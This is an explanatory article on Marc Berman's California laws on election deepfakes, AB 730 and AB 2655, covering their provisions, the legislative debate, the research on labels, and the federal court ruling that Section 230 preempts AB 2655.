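# Marc Berman's California bills on election deepfakes and AI-generated content

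## Marc Berman and his 2019 election deepfake law, AB 730

Marc Berman is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, and has written several of the state's laws on deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with software so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Berman's first law on election deepfakes, AB 730 (2019), lets candidates sue over deceptive recordings of themselves that circulate shortly before an election. He later wrote AB 2655 (2024), which required large online platforms to remove or label such material. A federal judge struck it down in 2025. Berman also wrote two laws on sexual images, AB 602 (2019) and AB 1831 (2024). "AB" stands for Assembly Bill, and the numbers restart with each two-year session.

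Berman grew up in Palo Alto, worked as a lawyer and served on the Palo Alto City Council before he entered the Assembly in December 2016. His district includes parts of Silicon Valley and the San Francisco Peninsula. In 2019 he chaired the Assembly's elections committee, which reviewed AB 730.

### Legal background

Federal law limits what a state can do about deepfakes in two ways. One limit is the First Amendment, which protects even many false statements, as the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). A state that restricts speech because of its content must generally satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive means of pursuing it. Courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional until the state proves otherwise, according to *AB 2355* (2024), an analysis of another election bill by staff of the California Assembly Committee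 on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Hardly anyone disputes that honest elections are a compelling aim, so arguments over election deepfake laws are mostly about the means.

The other limit is Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that protects online services from liability for what their users post. It also bars liability under any inconsistent state law, an example of preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The protection extends beyond damages. Courts have long relied on it to refuse injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) against websites over their users' posts, as the California Supreme Court did in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). A candidate can therefore sue the person who posts a fake but usually not the site that hosts it.

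### What AB 730 prohibits

AB 730 began as a bill about the privacy of people who preregister to vote, and Berman turned it into a deepfake bill in June 2019. In *Berman Introduces Legislation to Combat Nefarious 'Deepfakes,' Protect Election Integrity* (2019), the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman pointed to an altered video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. The alteration was crude, but the video got more than three million views.

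Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) on October 3, 2019. It prohibits any "person, committee, or other entity" from distributing "materially deceptive audio or visual media" of a candidate within 60 days of an election in which the candidate is on the ballot. A recording is materially deceptive if someone has intentionally manipulated it in a way that would make a reasonable person both mistake it for authentic and form a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would give. The manipulation need not involve AI, so an ordinary video that someone has slowed down can qualify.

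AB 730 applies only to a distributor who acts with actual malice, which here means knowing that the recording is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The distributor must also intend to damage the candidate's reputation or to trick voters into supporting or rejecting the candidate. Someone who forwards a fake in the honest belief that it is real does not violate the law.

AB 730 allows the same recording if it carries a label, a requirement that candidates can enforce by suing. The required words are "This video has been manipulated", with "image" or "audio" in place of "video" where appropriate. On a video, they must stay on screen throughout, in letters no smaller than the largest other text. In an audio recording, a speaker must read them at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes.

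Only a candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the recording may sue under AB 730. The June draft would have let any registered voter ask for an injunction, as the state's 1998 law on doctored campaign photographs did. The change spared distributors many lawsuits from uninvolved voters, but it also means that when a candidate deceives voters with a flattering fake video of himself, an opponent who does not appear in it cannot sue. The 1998 law was prompted by that kind of case, in which a candidate for the Illinois legislature had pasted his own face over someone else's in a picture of a bill signing.

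The candidate can seek an injunction and damages, and courts must give the case precedence on their calendars. The candidate must prove the case by "clear and convincing evidence", a heavier burden than the usual civil standard. The court may make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so a candidate who brings a weak suit also takes a financial risk. The text contains no criminal penalty, although Berman told the Assembly's elections committee in August 2026 that the law "makes it a crime" to spread such recordings, according to a hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2026).

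Several exemptions narrow the law further:

- Satire and parody are exempt.
- Broadcasters are exempt when someone pays them to air the material, and also in genuine news coverage if they acknowledge that there are questions about its authenticity.
- Newspapers, magazines and websites that routinely carry news are exempt if they state clearly that the recording does not accurately represent the candidate.
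- Online services keep whatever immunity Section 230 gives them.

AB 730 would not have covered the Pelosi video. It spread in May 2019, well before the 60-day period leading up to her next election, and on platforms that Section 230 protects.

### Arguments for and against

Berman argued mainly that voters have a right to know when someone has manipulated what they see and hear. In the press release on the signing, *New Election Integrity Measure Signed into Law in Anticipation of 2020 Election* (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, 2019), he said California had to act because of "total inaction at the federal level". He also warned of the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake once convincing fakes are common. His example was Gabon, where opponents of the president denounced a video of him as a deepfake and soldiers attempted a coup a week later.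 The example supports the worry about distrust better than it supports the law, since requiring labels on fakes doesn't help when people refuse to believe a real video.

The American Civil Liberties Union in California and the state's broadcasters, cable companies and news publishers joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in opposing the bill. In the foundation's *Senate Floor Alert* (August 2019), a letter urging state senators to vote no, they argued that federal law would prevent the bill from applying to social media and many television advertisements, where voters were most likely to see deepfakes. Voters might then trust anything without a label. The opponents also argued that the bill could create a liar's dividend, because a candidate could sue over a genuine recording, call it fake, and benefit from the doubt when no court would rule before election day. They objected that the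 bill would burden parody, commentary and re-enactments of real events, and that candidates could already sue for defamation or answer a false recording in public.

The exemption for satire and parody in the signed text meets one of these complaints. The objection about timing was harder to meet. The news publishers relied on *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), in which a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against false campaign statements, partly because nothing guaranteed a decision before the vote. They said that precedence on a court calendar gives no such guarantee either. Their argument appears in *AB 730* (2019), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting, which Berman chaired. The Ohio ruling came from a different federal circuit and does not bind courts in California, but its reasoning applies easily there too.

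The same analysis also quotes Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, who supported an earlier version of the bill. He argued that deepfakes add nothing to the marketplace of ideas and that the First Amendment does not protect defamation of public figures when the speaker knows the statement is false or recklessly disregards the truth. He wrote that AB 730 "uses exactly this legal standard". The comparison to defamation is strong for a fake that ruins a candidate's reputation, but weaker for one meant to win the candidate votes, which AB 730 also prohibits and which would rarely be defamatory.

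Despite these doubts, the Senate passed the bill 29 to 7 and the Assembly gave final approval 67 to 4, according to LegiScan's *CA AB730* (2019).

### Extensions to 2031

AB 730 was due to expire on January 1, 2023, when the 1998 law on doctored photographs would have taken effect again. Berman's AB 972, which Newsom signed in September 2022, postponed the expiration to January 1, 2027.

Before that extension, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee looked for evidence of the law's effects in their analysis, *AB 972* (2022). They found no court rulings that invoked it and knew of no suits under it or against it. The only sign of an effect they found was that a deepfake app called Impressions had dropped Donald Trump from its list of celebrities in September 2020, citing AB 730 as one reason. Supporters can call that deterrence, but critics can fairly reply that removing Trump altogether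 also removed the parodies and labeled clips that AB 730 allows. The staff concluded that four more years of the law were unlikely to do major harm.

AB 730 now expires on January 1, 2031. Newsom signed the second extension, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), on September 19, 2026, a little over three months before the law would have lapsed. The bill did not change the law's substance. Berman argued that deepfakes had become easier to make and that people were using them more often to mislead voters. At the August hearing, he called the law "the floor", said Congress should do more, and complained that the courts had thwarted his other efforts. No organization registered opposition this time, although two committee members voted no.

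In 2025, a federal court found that AB 2839 (2024), a broader election deepfake law by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, failed strict scrutiny, and barred the state from enforcing it against the people who sued. Staff discussed the ruling in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 686* (2026) and saw no reason to think that the older and narrower AB 730 was also at risk. They may be right, because AB 730 requires malice and intent and reaches little beyond material that is close to defamation. But they cited no ruling on AB 730 itself, and a defendant could still raise the objections made in 2019.

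### Whether AB 730 was the first such law

Berman has called AB 730 "the first law of its kind in the country", most recently in his office's constituent newsletter, *Leading on Common Sense AI Safety* (2025). He said there that he was the first legislator in the country to write a law against AI-generated deepfakes of candidates.

The governor of Texas signed an election deepfake law, SB 751, on June 14, 2019 (Plural Policy, *SB 751*, 2019), ten days before Berman's office announced his deepfake bill. SB 751 took effect on September 1, a month before Newsom signed AB 730. The Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), the sponsor cites the spread of AI tools as the reason for the law. Berman described the Texas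 law in an October 2019 press release and noted that it was already in effect.

The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of California's later deepfake laws, called California "the second state to adopt a labeling requirement" in *New California 'deep-fake' laws threaten political speech* (2024). The order is right if R Street meant that Texas was first, but the Texas law bans deepfake videos, and its official summary includes no labeling provision. Unlike the Texas law, AB 730 covers audio and still images as well as video, and it relies on civil suits. Berman could perhaps claim to have written the first law that combined a label with a candidate's right to sue, but the broader claim to be first is wrong. His claim that other states followed is better supported, since R Street counted 16 more with a similar approach by 2024.

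### Berman's general view of AI

Berman wrote the 2025 newsletter to oppose a provision in President Trump's budget bill. He said it would invalidate existing state laws regulating the AI industry and bar new ones for ten years. He argued that government should "foster constructive uses of AI" and pass laws against its abuses, and that California had acted because Congress had not. He listed AB 730, AB 2655 and AB 1831 among the laws at risk. AB 730 was a debatable example because it applies to people who distribute manipulated recordings, whether or not they used AI.

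In May 2025 Berman signed a letter from California legislators to Congress, which the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan published in *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The signatories conceded that a "patchwork" of differing state rules was undesirable and said they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI systems. Until then, they wanted states to serve as "laboratories" whose laws Congress could copy. The dispute continued after the budget bill, and in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. State Senator Josh Becker replied that both parties had already rejected the idea, as his office reported in *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order* (2025).

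Berman's AI bills also cover education. Newsom signed AB 2876 in September 2024. According to the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *2024 Bills* (2024), it directs the Instructional Quality Commission, a state body that works on school curricula, to add AI literacy to the guidelines for core subjects. The commission has to do so only when it next revises those guidelines, so the effect on classrooms will be gradual.

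AB 1864, which became law on September 30, 2026, concerns synthetic DNA and RNA, which laboratories can order from companies or make on site with benchtop machines. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), suppliers of the genetic material or the machines may not produce or sell them in California unless they follow a federal screening framework from September 2024 and publicly attest that they do. Under the framework, suppliers should check orders for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate and report suspicious orders. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $5,000 a day.

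Berman argued in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis, *AB 1864* (2026), that innovation "cannot come at the expense of protecting public health" and that the state needed enforceable rules to keep gene synthesis from producing bioweapons. Legislative staff made the argument about AI, writing that it reduces the expertise a person needs to make such weapons. They cited a 2025 preprint in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Anthropic supported the bill, and the committee received no opposition.

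AB 1864 also fits Berman's view of when a state should step in. The screening framework came from a 2023 executive order on AI by President Biden, which Trump rescinded within hours of returning to office. California has now made the framework binding on companies that do business in the state. Newsom vetoed a similar bill by another legislator in 2021, partly because its funding would not work and partly because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to address an international problem.

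## What AB 2655 required of online platforms

AB 2655 (2024) required large online platforms to remove or label a deceptive election deepfake within 72 hours of a California resident reporting it, regardless of who had posted it. AB 730 had imposed no duty on platforms. It let a candidate sue the person who spread a deceptive recording, but that person might be anonymous or abroad, and the recording could stay online in the meantime. AB 2655 took effect on January 1, 2025, and a federal judge struck it down that August.

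### Platforms, recordings and people covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) applied to "large online platforms". These were public websites, apps, search engines, advertising networks, and video and social media services with at least one million California users in the previous 12 months.

AB 2655 defined "materially deceptive content" as audio or visual media digitally created or modified in a way that would lead a reasonable person to mistake it for a genuine recording. It excluded only minor edits that did not significantly change the meaning, such as adjusting the brightness of a picture or removing background noise. It did not repeat AB 730's "fundamentally different" test.

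AB 2655 was hard to apply to selectively edited clips. In August 2024 the Harris campaign posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that the "anti-union" label sometimes fits Republicans. The clip stopped just before he added that it did not fit him or Donald Trump. Every word was real, and it is unclear whether trimming the clip made it materially deceptive. Lawyers for X Corp., which owns the social network X, used this example in the appeal over the law (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*).

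The law protected candidates, elections officials and elected officials. "Candidates" included people running for president, vice president, Congress, the state legislature and statewide offices such as governor, but not those running for mayor or city council. Supporters sometimes overlooked this limit. Common Cause's *CITED*, a note defending the law, gave the example of a fake video of a local mayor taking a bribe just before election day. A mayor was not a candidate under the final text. Platforms had to remove fakes of other elected officials only if the fakes were likely to undermine confidence in an election's outcome, which a fake video of a bribe would rarely do.

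### Removal and labels

A platform had to act on a post only if someone had reported it and the platform knew that the post met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact. The law's text did not require malice in distributing the fake, although Common Cause said it did. A platform had to remove a fake even if the poster believed it was real.

| Reported content | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
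| A candidate shown doing or saying something they did not, if likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances | Remove | 120 days before an election through election day |
| An elections official falsely shown on the job, if likely to undermine confidence in a result | Remove | 120 days before to 60 days after |
| An elected official falsely shown influencing a California election, if likely to undermine confidence in a result | Remove | 120 days before through election day |
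| The same content posted outside the removal period, and other materially deceptive content in campaign advertisements or posts about candidates, voting or vote counting | Label | Six months before through election day, or to 60 days after if it concerns election officials, equipment or the count |

The label had to read "This video has been manipulated and is not authentic", with "image" or "audio" replacing "video" where appropriate, and users had to be able to click on it for an explanation. For content in a language other than English, the label had to appear in both that language and English.

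AB 730 made any fake lawful if it was labeled, but under AB 2655 a label prevented removal only when candidates had faked their own words or actions. X Corp.'s lawyers pointed out that this exemption would not cover a 2023 Republican advertisement with AI-generated scenes of a second Biden term, although its caption disclosed the use of AI. The state could answer that the law would not apply to such an advertisement because a clear caption keeps a reasonable person from mistaking the images for real ones.

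California usually holds two statewide elections in an election year, so the removal period, which Berman described as short, would usually have applied twice. In 2026, with a primary on June 2 and a general election on November 3, the two removal periods would have covered 242 days. The labeling periods would have overlapped and run from early December 2025 to November 3.

After removing a fake, a platform also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify identical or substantially similar copies, and remove them once it discovered them or was told about them. X Corp.'s lawyers read this as a duty to monitor users' posts. The wording is ambiguous because a platform can hardly "identify" copies without looking for them, yet it had to remove them only after it found them or someone reported them.

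### How a report would have worked

Suppose a large video site had hosted a fake audio clip in which a candidate for Congress seemed to promise a donor her vote, and the candidate had reported it at 9 a.m. on a Sunday, 30 days before the election. The site would have had to tell her by 9 p.m. on Monday, 36 hours later, what it had or had not done. It would have had to remove the clip by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, or sooner if it decided before then that the clip met the law's conditions.

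Most of those conditions would have been easy to check. She is running for a covered office, the election is less than 120 days away, and a promise to sell her vote would damage her reputation. Deciding whether the clip was fake would have been harder. If the site had only her denial and an uncertain result from detection software, it could have argued that leaving the clip up was not reckless. The law did not specify how much checking was enough.

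If the site had replied on Monday that it considered the clip genuine, the candidate could have sued immediately. She would have had to prove her case by clear and convincing evidence, and the court would have had to give it precedence. The court could have ordered the site to remove the clip but not awarded her damages. If the clip had appeared five months before the election, the site would have had to label it rather than remove it. If she had been running for city council, the site would probably have had no duty at all.

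### Exemptions and enforcement

The law exempted satire and parody but did not define them. It also exempted online newspapers and magazines if they clearly disclosed that the material was not accurate, and broadcasters' news coverage on similar terms. Broadcasters could also air paid advertisements if they had told the buyers their rules on such material, or if federal law required them to air the advertisements.

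The First Amendment Coalition, a press freedom group, objected that the condition for newspapers amounted to a compulsory disclaimer. Its legal director, David Loy (2024), told the governor in *Request for veto* that the bill would intrude on editors' discretion. The problem was narrower than he suggested, because a news site with fewer than a million California users had no duties under the law.

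Any candidate, elected official or elections official who had reported a post could seek an injunction, whether or not they appeared in it. This apparently closed a gap in AB 730 by letting a candidate act against a fake video that an opponent used to flatter himself. The state attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could also sue, without reporting the post first. Ordinary users could report posts but not sue, and the law gave no remedy to someone whose genuine video a platform removed by mistake.

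### Passage through the legislature

Berman introduced AB 2655 on February 14, 2024 to extend AB 730's prohibition indefinitely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*. On March 13, he presented it as a bill on online platforms alongside the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, according to his office's *Democracy Leaders Introduce Solutions to Curb Emerging Digital Threats* (2024). The initiative, launched the year before by the voting and government reform group California Common Cause, became the bill's sponsor.

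The legislators at the launch all cited a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, according to Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Float Bills to Reduce AI Election Risks*. AB 2655 applied to online platforms, so it would not have stopped that telephone call.

The early drafts were much stricter. In April, the bill required platforms to block deceptive content without waiting for a report, whenever they knew or should have known it was deceptive. Any Californian who had reported a post could sue. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Elections (2024) doubted that platforms could block such content accurately at scale. To judge a single post, a platform might need to know who was running, when the election was, and whether the candidate had really said the words. The staff added that the bill's limits might help it survive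 in court but could also make it less effective.

In July, Senate staff warned that the bill would probably face challenges under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), they noted that it made platforms potentially liable for failing to block what users posted. Berman agreed to several changes:

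- Winning plaintiffs could no longer recover their legal fees, which a court might have considered a form of liability that Section 230 bars.
- Platforms would be responsible only if they knew that content met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact.
- Platforms no longer had to keep copies of blocked or labeled content for five years, or to carry candidates' labeled fakes of themselves.
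- The bill no longer applied to "sending" content, which might have forced platforms to scan private messages.

The Senate staff thought these amendments would help, and said it was "far from settled law" nationally that Section 230 bars injunctions. In April, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had concluded that Section 230 does bar them. Their view was a serious problem for AB 2655, because injunctions were the bill's only remaining remedy.

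On August 15 the California Legislature shortened AB 2655's labeling period from a year to six months. On August 23 it required platforms to remove content after a report instead of blocking it in advance, and dropped local candidates and poll workers from the bill.

The Assembly passed an earlier version of AB 2655 56 to 1 in May. The Senate passed the final version 31 to 9 on August 27, and the Assembly approved it 59 to 8 the next day, according to Plural Policy's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). Supporters included the League of Women Voters of California, labor unions and the California State Sheriffs' Association. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, as did the American Civil Liberties Union in California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group.

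### The September 2024 package

Newsom signed AB 2655 and two other election bills on September 17, 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). One of them, Gail Pellerin's AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive election material. It was the only one of the three due to take effect before the 2024 presidential election (Skadden, *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content*, 2024), but a federal judge blocked most of it a month before the vote.

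The third bill, AB 2355 by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, requires political committees to disclose when they use AI to generate or substantially alter images, audio or video in their advertisements. The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, enforces it. AB 2355 does not prohibit any content or affect Section 230. Oakland Privacy, which opposed AB 2655, supported AB 2355 and argued that a disclosure rule would not suppress properly labeled speech, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Political advertisements* (2024). The committee had received no timely opposition to AB 2355.

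To comply with the new rules, Google announced a form in January 2025 for California residents to report election advertisements, according to PPC Land's *California adds new rules to combat AI deepfakes in elections*.

### Berman's case for the law

Berman argued that AI had made it easy for almost anyone to produce convincing fakes. In his office's press release, *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, he gave the example of a realistic video of a candidate taking a bribe or claiming to have hacked voting machines. According to the release, many platforms were cutting the teams that deal with harmful content just as the problem was peaking.

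Berman and Jonathan Mehta Stein, the head of California Common Cause, argued in a Sacramento Bee article that because platforms host political debate and profit from it, they owe the public some minimal effort to protect it (Berman (2024), in *A California bill would ban deepfakes that could swing the election*). They cited a poll in which 73% of California voters said the state government had a responsibility to act on digital threats to elections.

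Their foreign examples show that political deepfakes can cause harm, but not that they change election results. One was a fake video of Ukraine's president ordering his troops to surrender, which was unrelated to an election. Another was a sexual deepfake of Cara Hunter, a candidate in Northern Ireland, who called the experience horrific but won her seat.

Berman and Stein also warned that a single deepfake on the eve of a close presidential election could decide it. AB 2655 was poorly suited to that case because a platform that took the full 72 hours to judge a fake posted the night before the vote could leave it up until after the polls had closed. The article also described the bill as blocking posts and protecting poll workers, although the August amendments had removed both features.

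Federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to search for it. This undercuts the argument that the extra work under AB 2655 would be reasonable because platforms already had to review posts for such material. The comparison is also weak because a reviewer can often recognize an abusive image from the image alone, while judging a political fake may require knowing what a candidate actually said.

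### Objections and replies

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, predicted that platforms would receive a flood of complaints, many of them frivolous attempts to silence opponents. In *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, Aaron Terr argued that platforms would try to stay out of court by removing too much content, as he said they already do with copyright complaints. AB 2655 had fewer safeguards than the copyright system, which lets users contest a removal by filing a counter-notice.

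X Corp.'s figures support the worry about volume. The company received about 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, though these came from around the world and concerned all kinds of content. Its lawyers also said that at least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026, but that number is inflated because 539 of them are county and city clerks, who were elections officials under the law.

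Supporters replied that the law covered only fakes that would fool a reasonable person, exempted satire, and exposed platforms only to injunctions. The lack of damages reduced the pressure to remove posts. But under AB 2655 a platform could still be sued for leaving a post up and not for taking it down, so removal would usually be the safer choice.

The R Street Institute objected to the move from labeling deepfakes to removing them. It argued that the state was making companies censor political speech on its behalf and that legislators could later extend the approach to public health or education. It considered more speech the better answer to false information.

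A coalition of supporters that included the public employees' union AFSCME replied that the bill relied mainly on transparency and used bans only at the most important moments, but the length of the removal periods weakens this reply. The initiative that sponsored the bill said platforms would not have to judge controversial opinions, only "provably false content". That is fair for a crude fabrication, but less so for an edited clip or a realistic parody, whose meaning the platform would have to interpret.

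The sponsor also argued that the European Union's Digital Services Act already imposed similar duties on the largest platforms. But that law mainly requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections, and it sets no 72-hour deadline for removing a particular deepfake.

### Research on deepfakes and labels

Experiments have found that political deepfakes can fool people, but have not shown that they are uniquely persuasive. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports two experiments with 5,750 Americans. Up to half of the participants found fabricated videos of politicians credible, but the same false stories were about as credible when presented as text headlines or audio recordings. AB 2655 covered fake audio and video but not false written stories, which might have misled just as many voters. The data are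 from 2020, however, and fakes have since become much more realistic.

Labels seem to help somewhat. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans viewed social media posts. Some labels said that AI had generated the content, while others warned that it could mislead. Every label tested reduced belief in the post's claims, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. AB 2655's label may have worked better than a bare mention of AI because it described the recording as "not authentic". The results partly support R Street's preference for labels over removal, although labels that reduce belief do not eliminate it.

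## How the courts dealt with AB 2655

John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled on August 5, 2025 that Section 230 preempts all of AB 2655. He did not decide whether the law also violates the First Amendment, but later that month he struck down its companion, AB 2839, on that ground. California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, and the appeal appears to still be pending as of December 2026.

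### The Harris parody video and the lawsuits

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI-generated imitation of her voice calls her "a deep state puppet" and says that Joe Biden has exposed his senility. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, who controls X Corp., reposted the video the same day, and it gained more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. This account comes from the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, filed in the appeal.

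According to the brief, legislators also sped up AB 2655 to satisfy Newsom. But the video can't have prompted the bill, because Berman had introduced it five months earlier. AB 2655 also might not have applied to the video, since the law exempted parody. X Corp.'s lawyers cite Newsom's statement on signing day that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal". However, he signed three election bills that day, and his words fit AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute deepfakes, better than AB 2655, which applied to platforms.

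Kohls sued on September 17, the day of the signing. Three more suits followed, and Mendez combined all four into *Kohls v. Bonta*, according to the court record in Pollard (2025). The defendants were the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and its secretary of state, Shirley Weber.

| Plaintiffs | Filed in 2024 | Claims against AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Kohls | September 17 | First and Fourteenth Amendments, California constitution |
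| The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert | September 30 | First and Fourteenth Amendments |
| X Corp. | November 14 | Section 230, First and Fourteenth Amendments |
| Rumble | November 27 | Section 230, First and Fourteenth Amendments |

The Babylon Bee is a satirical news site. Rickert, a California lawyer, said AB 2655 had kept her from reposting the Harris video and from posting AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump's arrest. These plaintiffs and Kohls feared that platforms would remove their posts. Their Fourteenth Amendment claim was that the law was too vague to follow.

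X Corp. and the video site Rumble objected to the duties themselves. Rumble said that its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, that its staff review content by hand, and that it knew of no software that could identify materially deceptive content.

The state agreed in November 2024 to suspend enforcement while the case went on, and Mendez approved extensions in January and June 2025. As a result, Bonta and Weber never enforced AB 2655 against a platform.

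### Why Mendez struck down the whole law

The main clause of Section 230, known as (c)(1), forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Under the Ninth Circuit's three-part test, restated in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the clause blocks a claim if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. X and Rumble plainly host other people's posts, so the dispute was about the word "publisher".

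Mendez held that every duty in AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers. Kurtzberg and colleagues, X Corp.'s lawyers, quote his reasoning at length. He reasoned that deciding whether to withdraw a post is ordinary publishing work, so punishing a platform for leaving a post up treats the platform as the publisher. He compared adding a label to editing because it changes how the post appears. The reporting form and the 36-hour reply existed only to support removal and labeling, so he struck them down too.

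Mendez's second reason for rejecting the reporting form was another clause, (c)(2)(B), which protects "any action taken" to give users the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. He considered a reporting form such a means, and AB 2655 allowed officials to sue a platform if they thought its form inadequate. California argues on appeal that a report does not let a user block anything, since the law determines what happens to the post. This ground looks weaker than the first. Congress wanted to protect companies that offer filters, and a platform sued for having no reporting form has taken no action for the clause to protect. But the state would have to defeat both grounds to save the reporting requirement.

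A court can sometimes sever the invalid part of a law and keep the rest, but Mendez found no part of AB 2655 to keep. He said that the law as a whole imposed "the State's preferred content-moderation scheme" under the threat of costly, expedited lawsuits, while Congress had wanted platforms to moderate themselves without such threats. He probably could not have saved anything useful, since a duty to accept reports would achieve little if platforms could ignore them.

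The judge also found that an injunction would serve the public, because platforms would otherwise remove too much content to avoid lawsuits. He called compliance "nearly impossible", partly because he accepted X Corp.'s inflated count of 866 candidates. The error does not affect his reading of Section 230, which would apply even if the law protected a single candidate.

### Which plaintiffs the judgment covers

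Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the day after the hearing that the platforms, the content creators and the satire site had all won. Mendez's written judgment of August 20, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), was narrower. He barred Bonta and Weber from enforcing any part of the law against X Corp. and Rumble, the only plaintiffs that had relied on Section 230. He also declared that applying AB 2655 to any other provider of an interactive computer service would be unlawful for the same reasons.

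The judge wrote that, because of the injunction, he would not rule on the two companies' constitutional claims "at this time". Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on a statute alone.

Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert still had constitutional claims, and Mendez told the parties to discuss them. They reached an agreement, which he signed on August 28 as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). Bonta and Weber agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. In return, the creators agreed that Mendez need not rule on the First Amendment question for now. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

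The agreement gave the creators almost everything they wanted, because a platform that the state cannot sue has much less reason to remove their posts. But neither order mentions candidates, who could also sue under AB 2655, so in theory a candidate could still ask a California court to order Facebook to remove a deepfake. Mendez's ruling would not bind that court, but the candidate would probably lose, since the California Supreme Court refused a similar injunction in *Hassell v. Bird*.

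### California's appeal

California appealed on September 19, 2025, and in January 2026 Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The plaintiffs filed their answers in March. X Corp.'s law firm, Cahill (2026), counted eleven briefs from outside groups supporting the plaintiffs. Their supporters included the trade group NetChoice (2026) and the free speech and technology groups FIRE and TechFreedom, which filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Campaign Legal Center had supported the state before Mendez.

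In July 2026, Alliance Defending Freedom's case page, *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, listed no argument or decision in the Ninth Circuit, and no ruling seems to have followed. The injunction and the agreement therefore appear to have remained in force through the November 2026 election.

In a separate case that August, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (Nguyen, 2026). That limit does not apply to the AB 2655 appeal, which comes from a final judgment.

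California concedes that X and Rumble are interactive computer services and that the posts come from other people. The appeal therefore depends on whether AB 2655 treats them as publishers. The state makes three main arguments that the law does not.

### Editorial discretion

California argues that Section 230 protects editorial choices and that AB 2655 gave platforms no such choice. If a reported deepfake met the law's conditions, a platform had to remove or label it "regardless of the platform's own thoughts or preferences" (state's brief, quoted in Kurtzberg et al.).

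X Corp. answers that platforms would still have had to make many difficult decisions, such as whether a video was parody or would harm a candidate's chances. More importantly, it argues that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's choice. It relies mainly on *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), in which a woman sued over fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not sue Yahoo for failing to remove them, because removing content is something publishers do. However, she could sue over Yahoo's promise to remove them, because a promise creates a separate duty.

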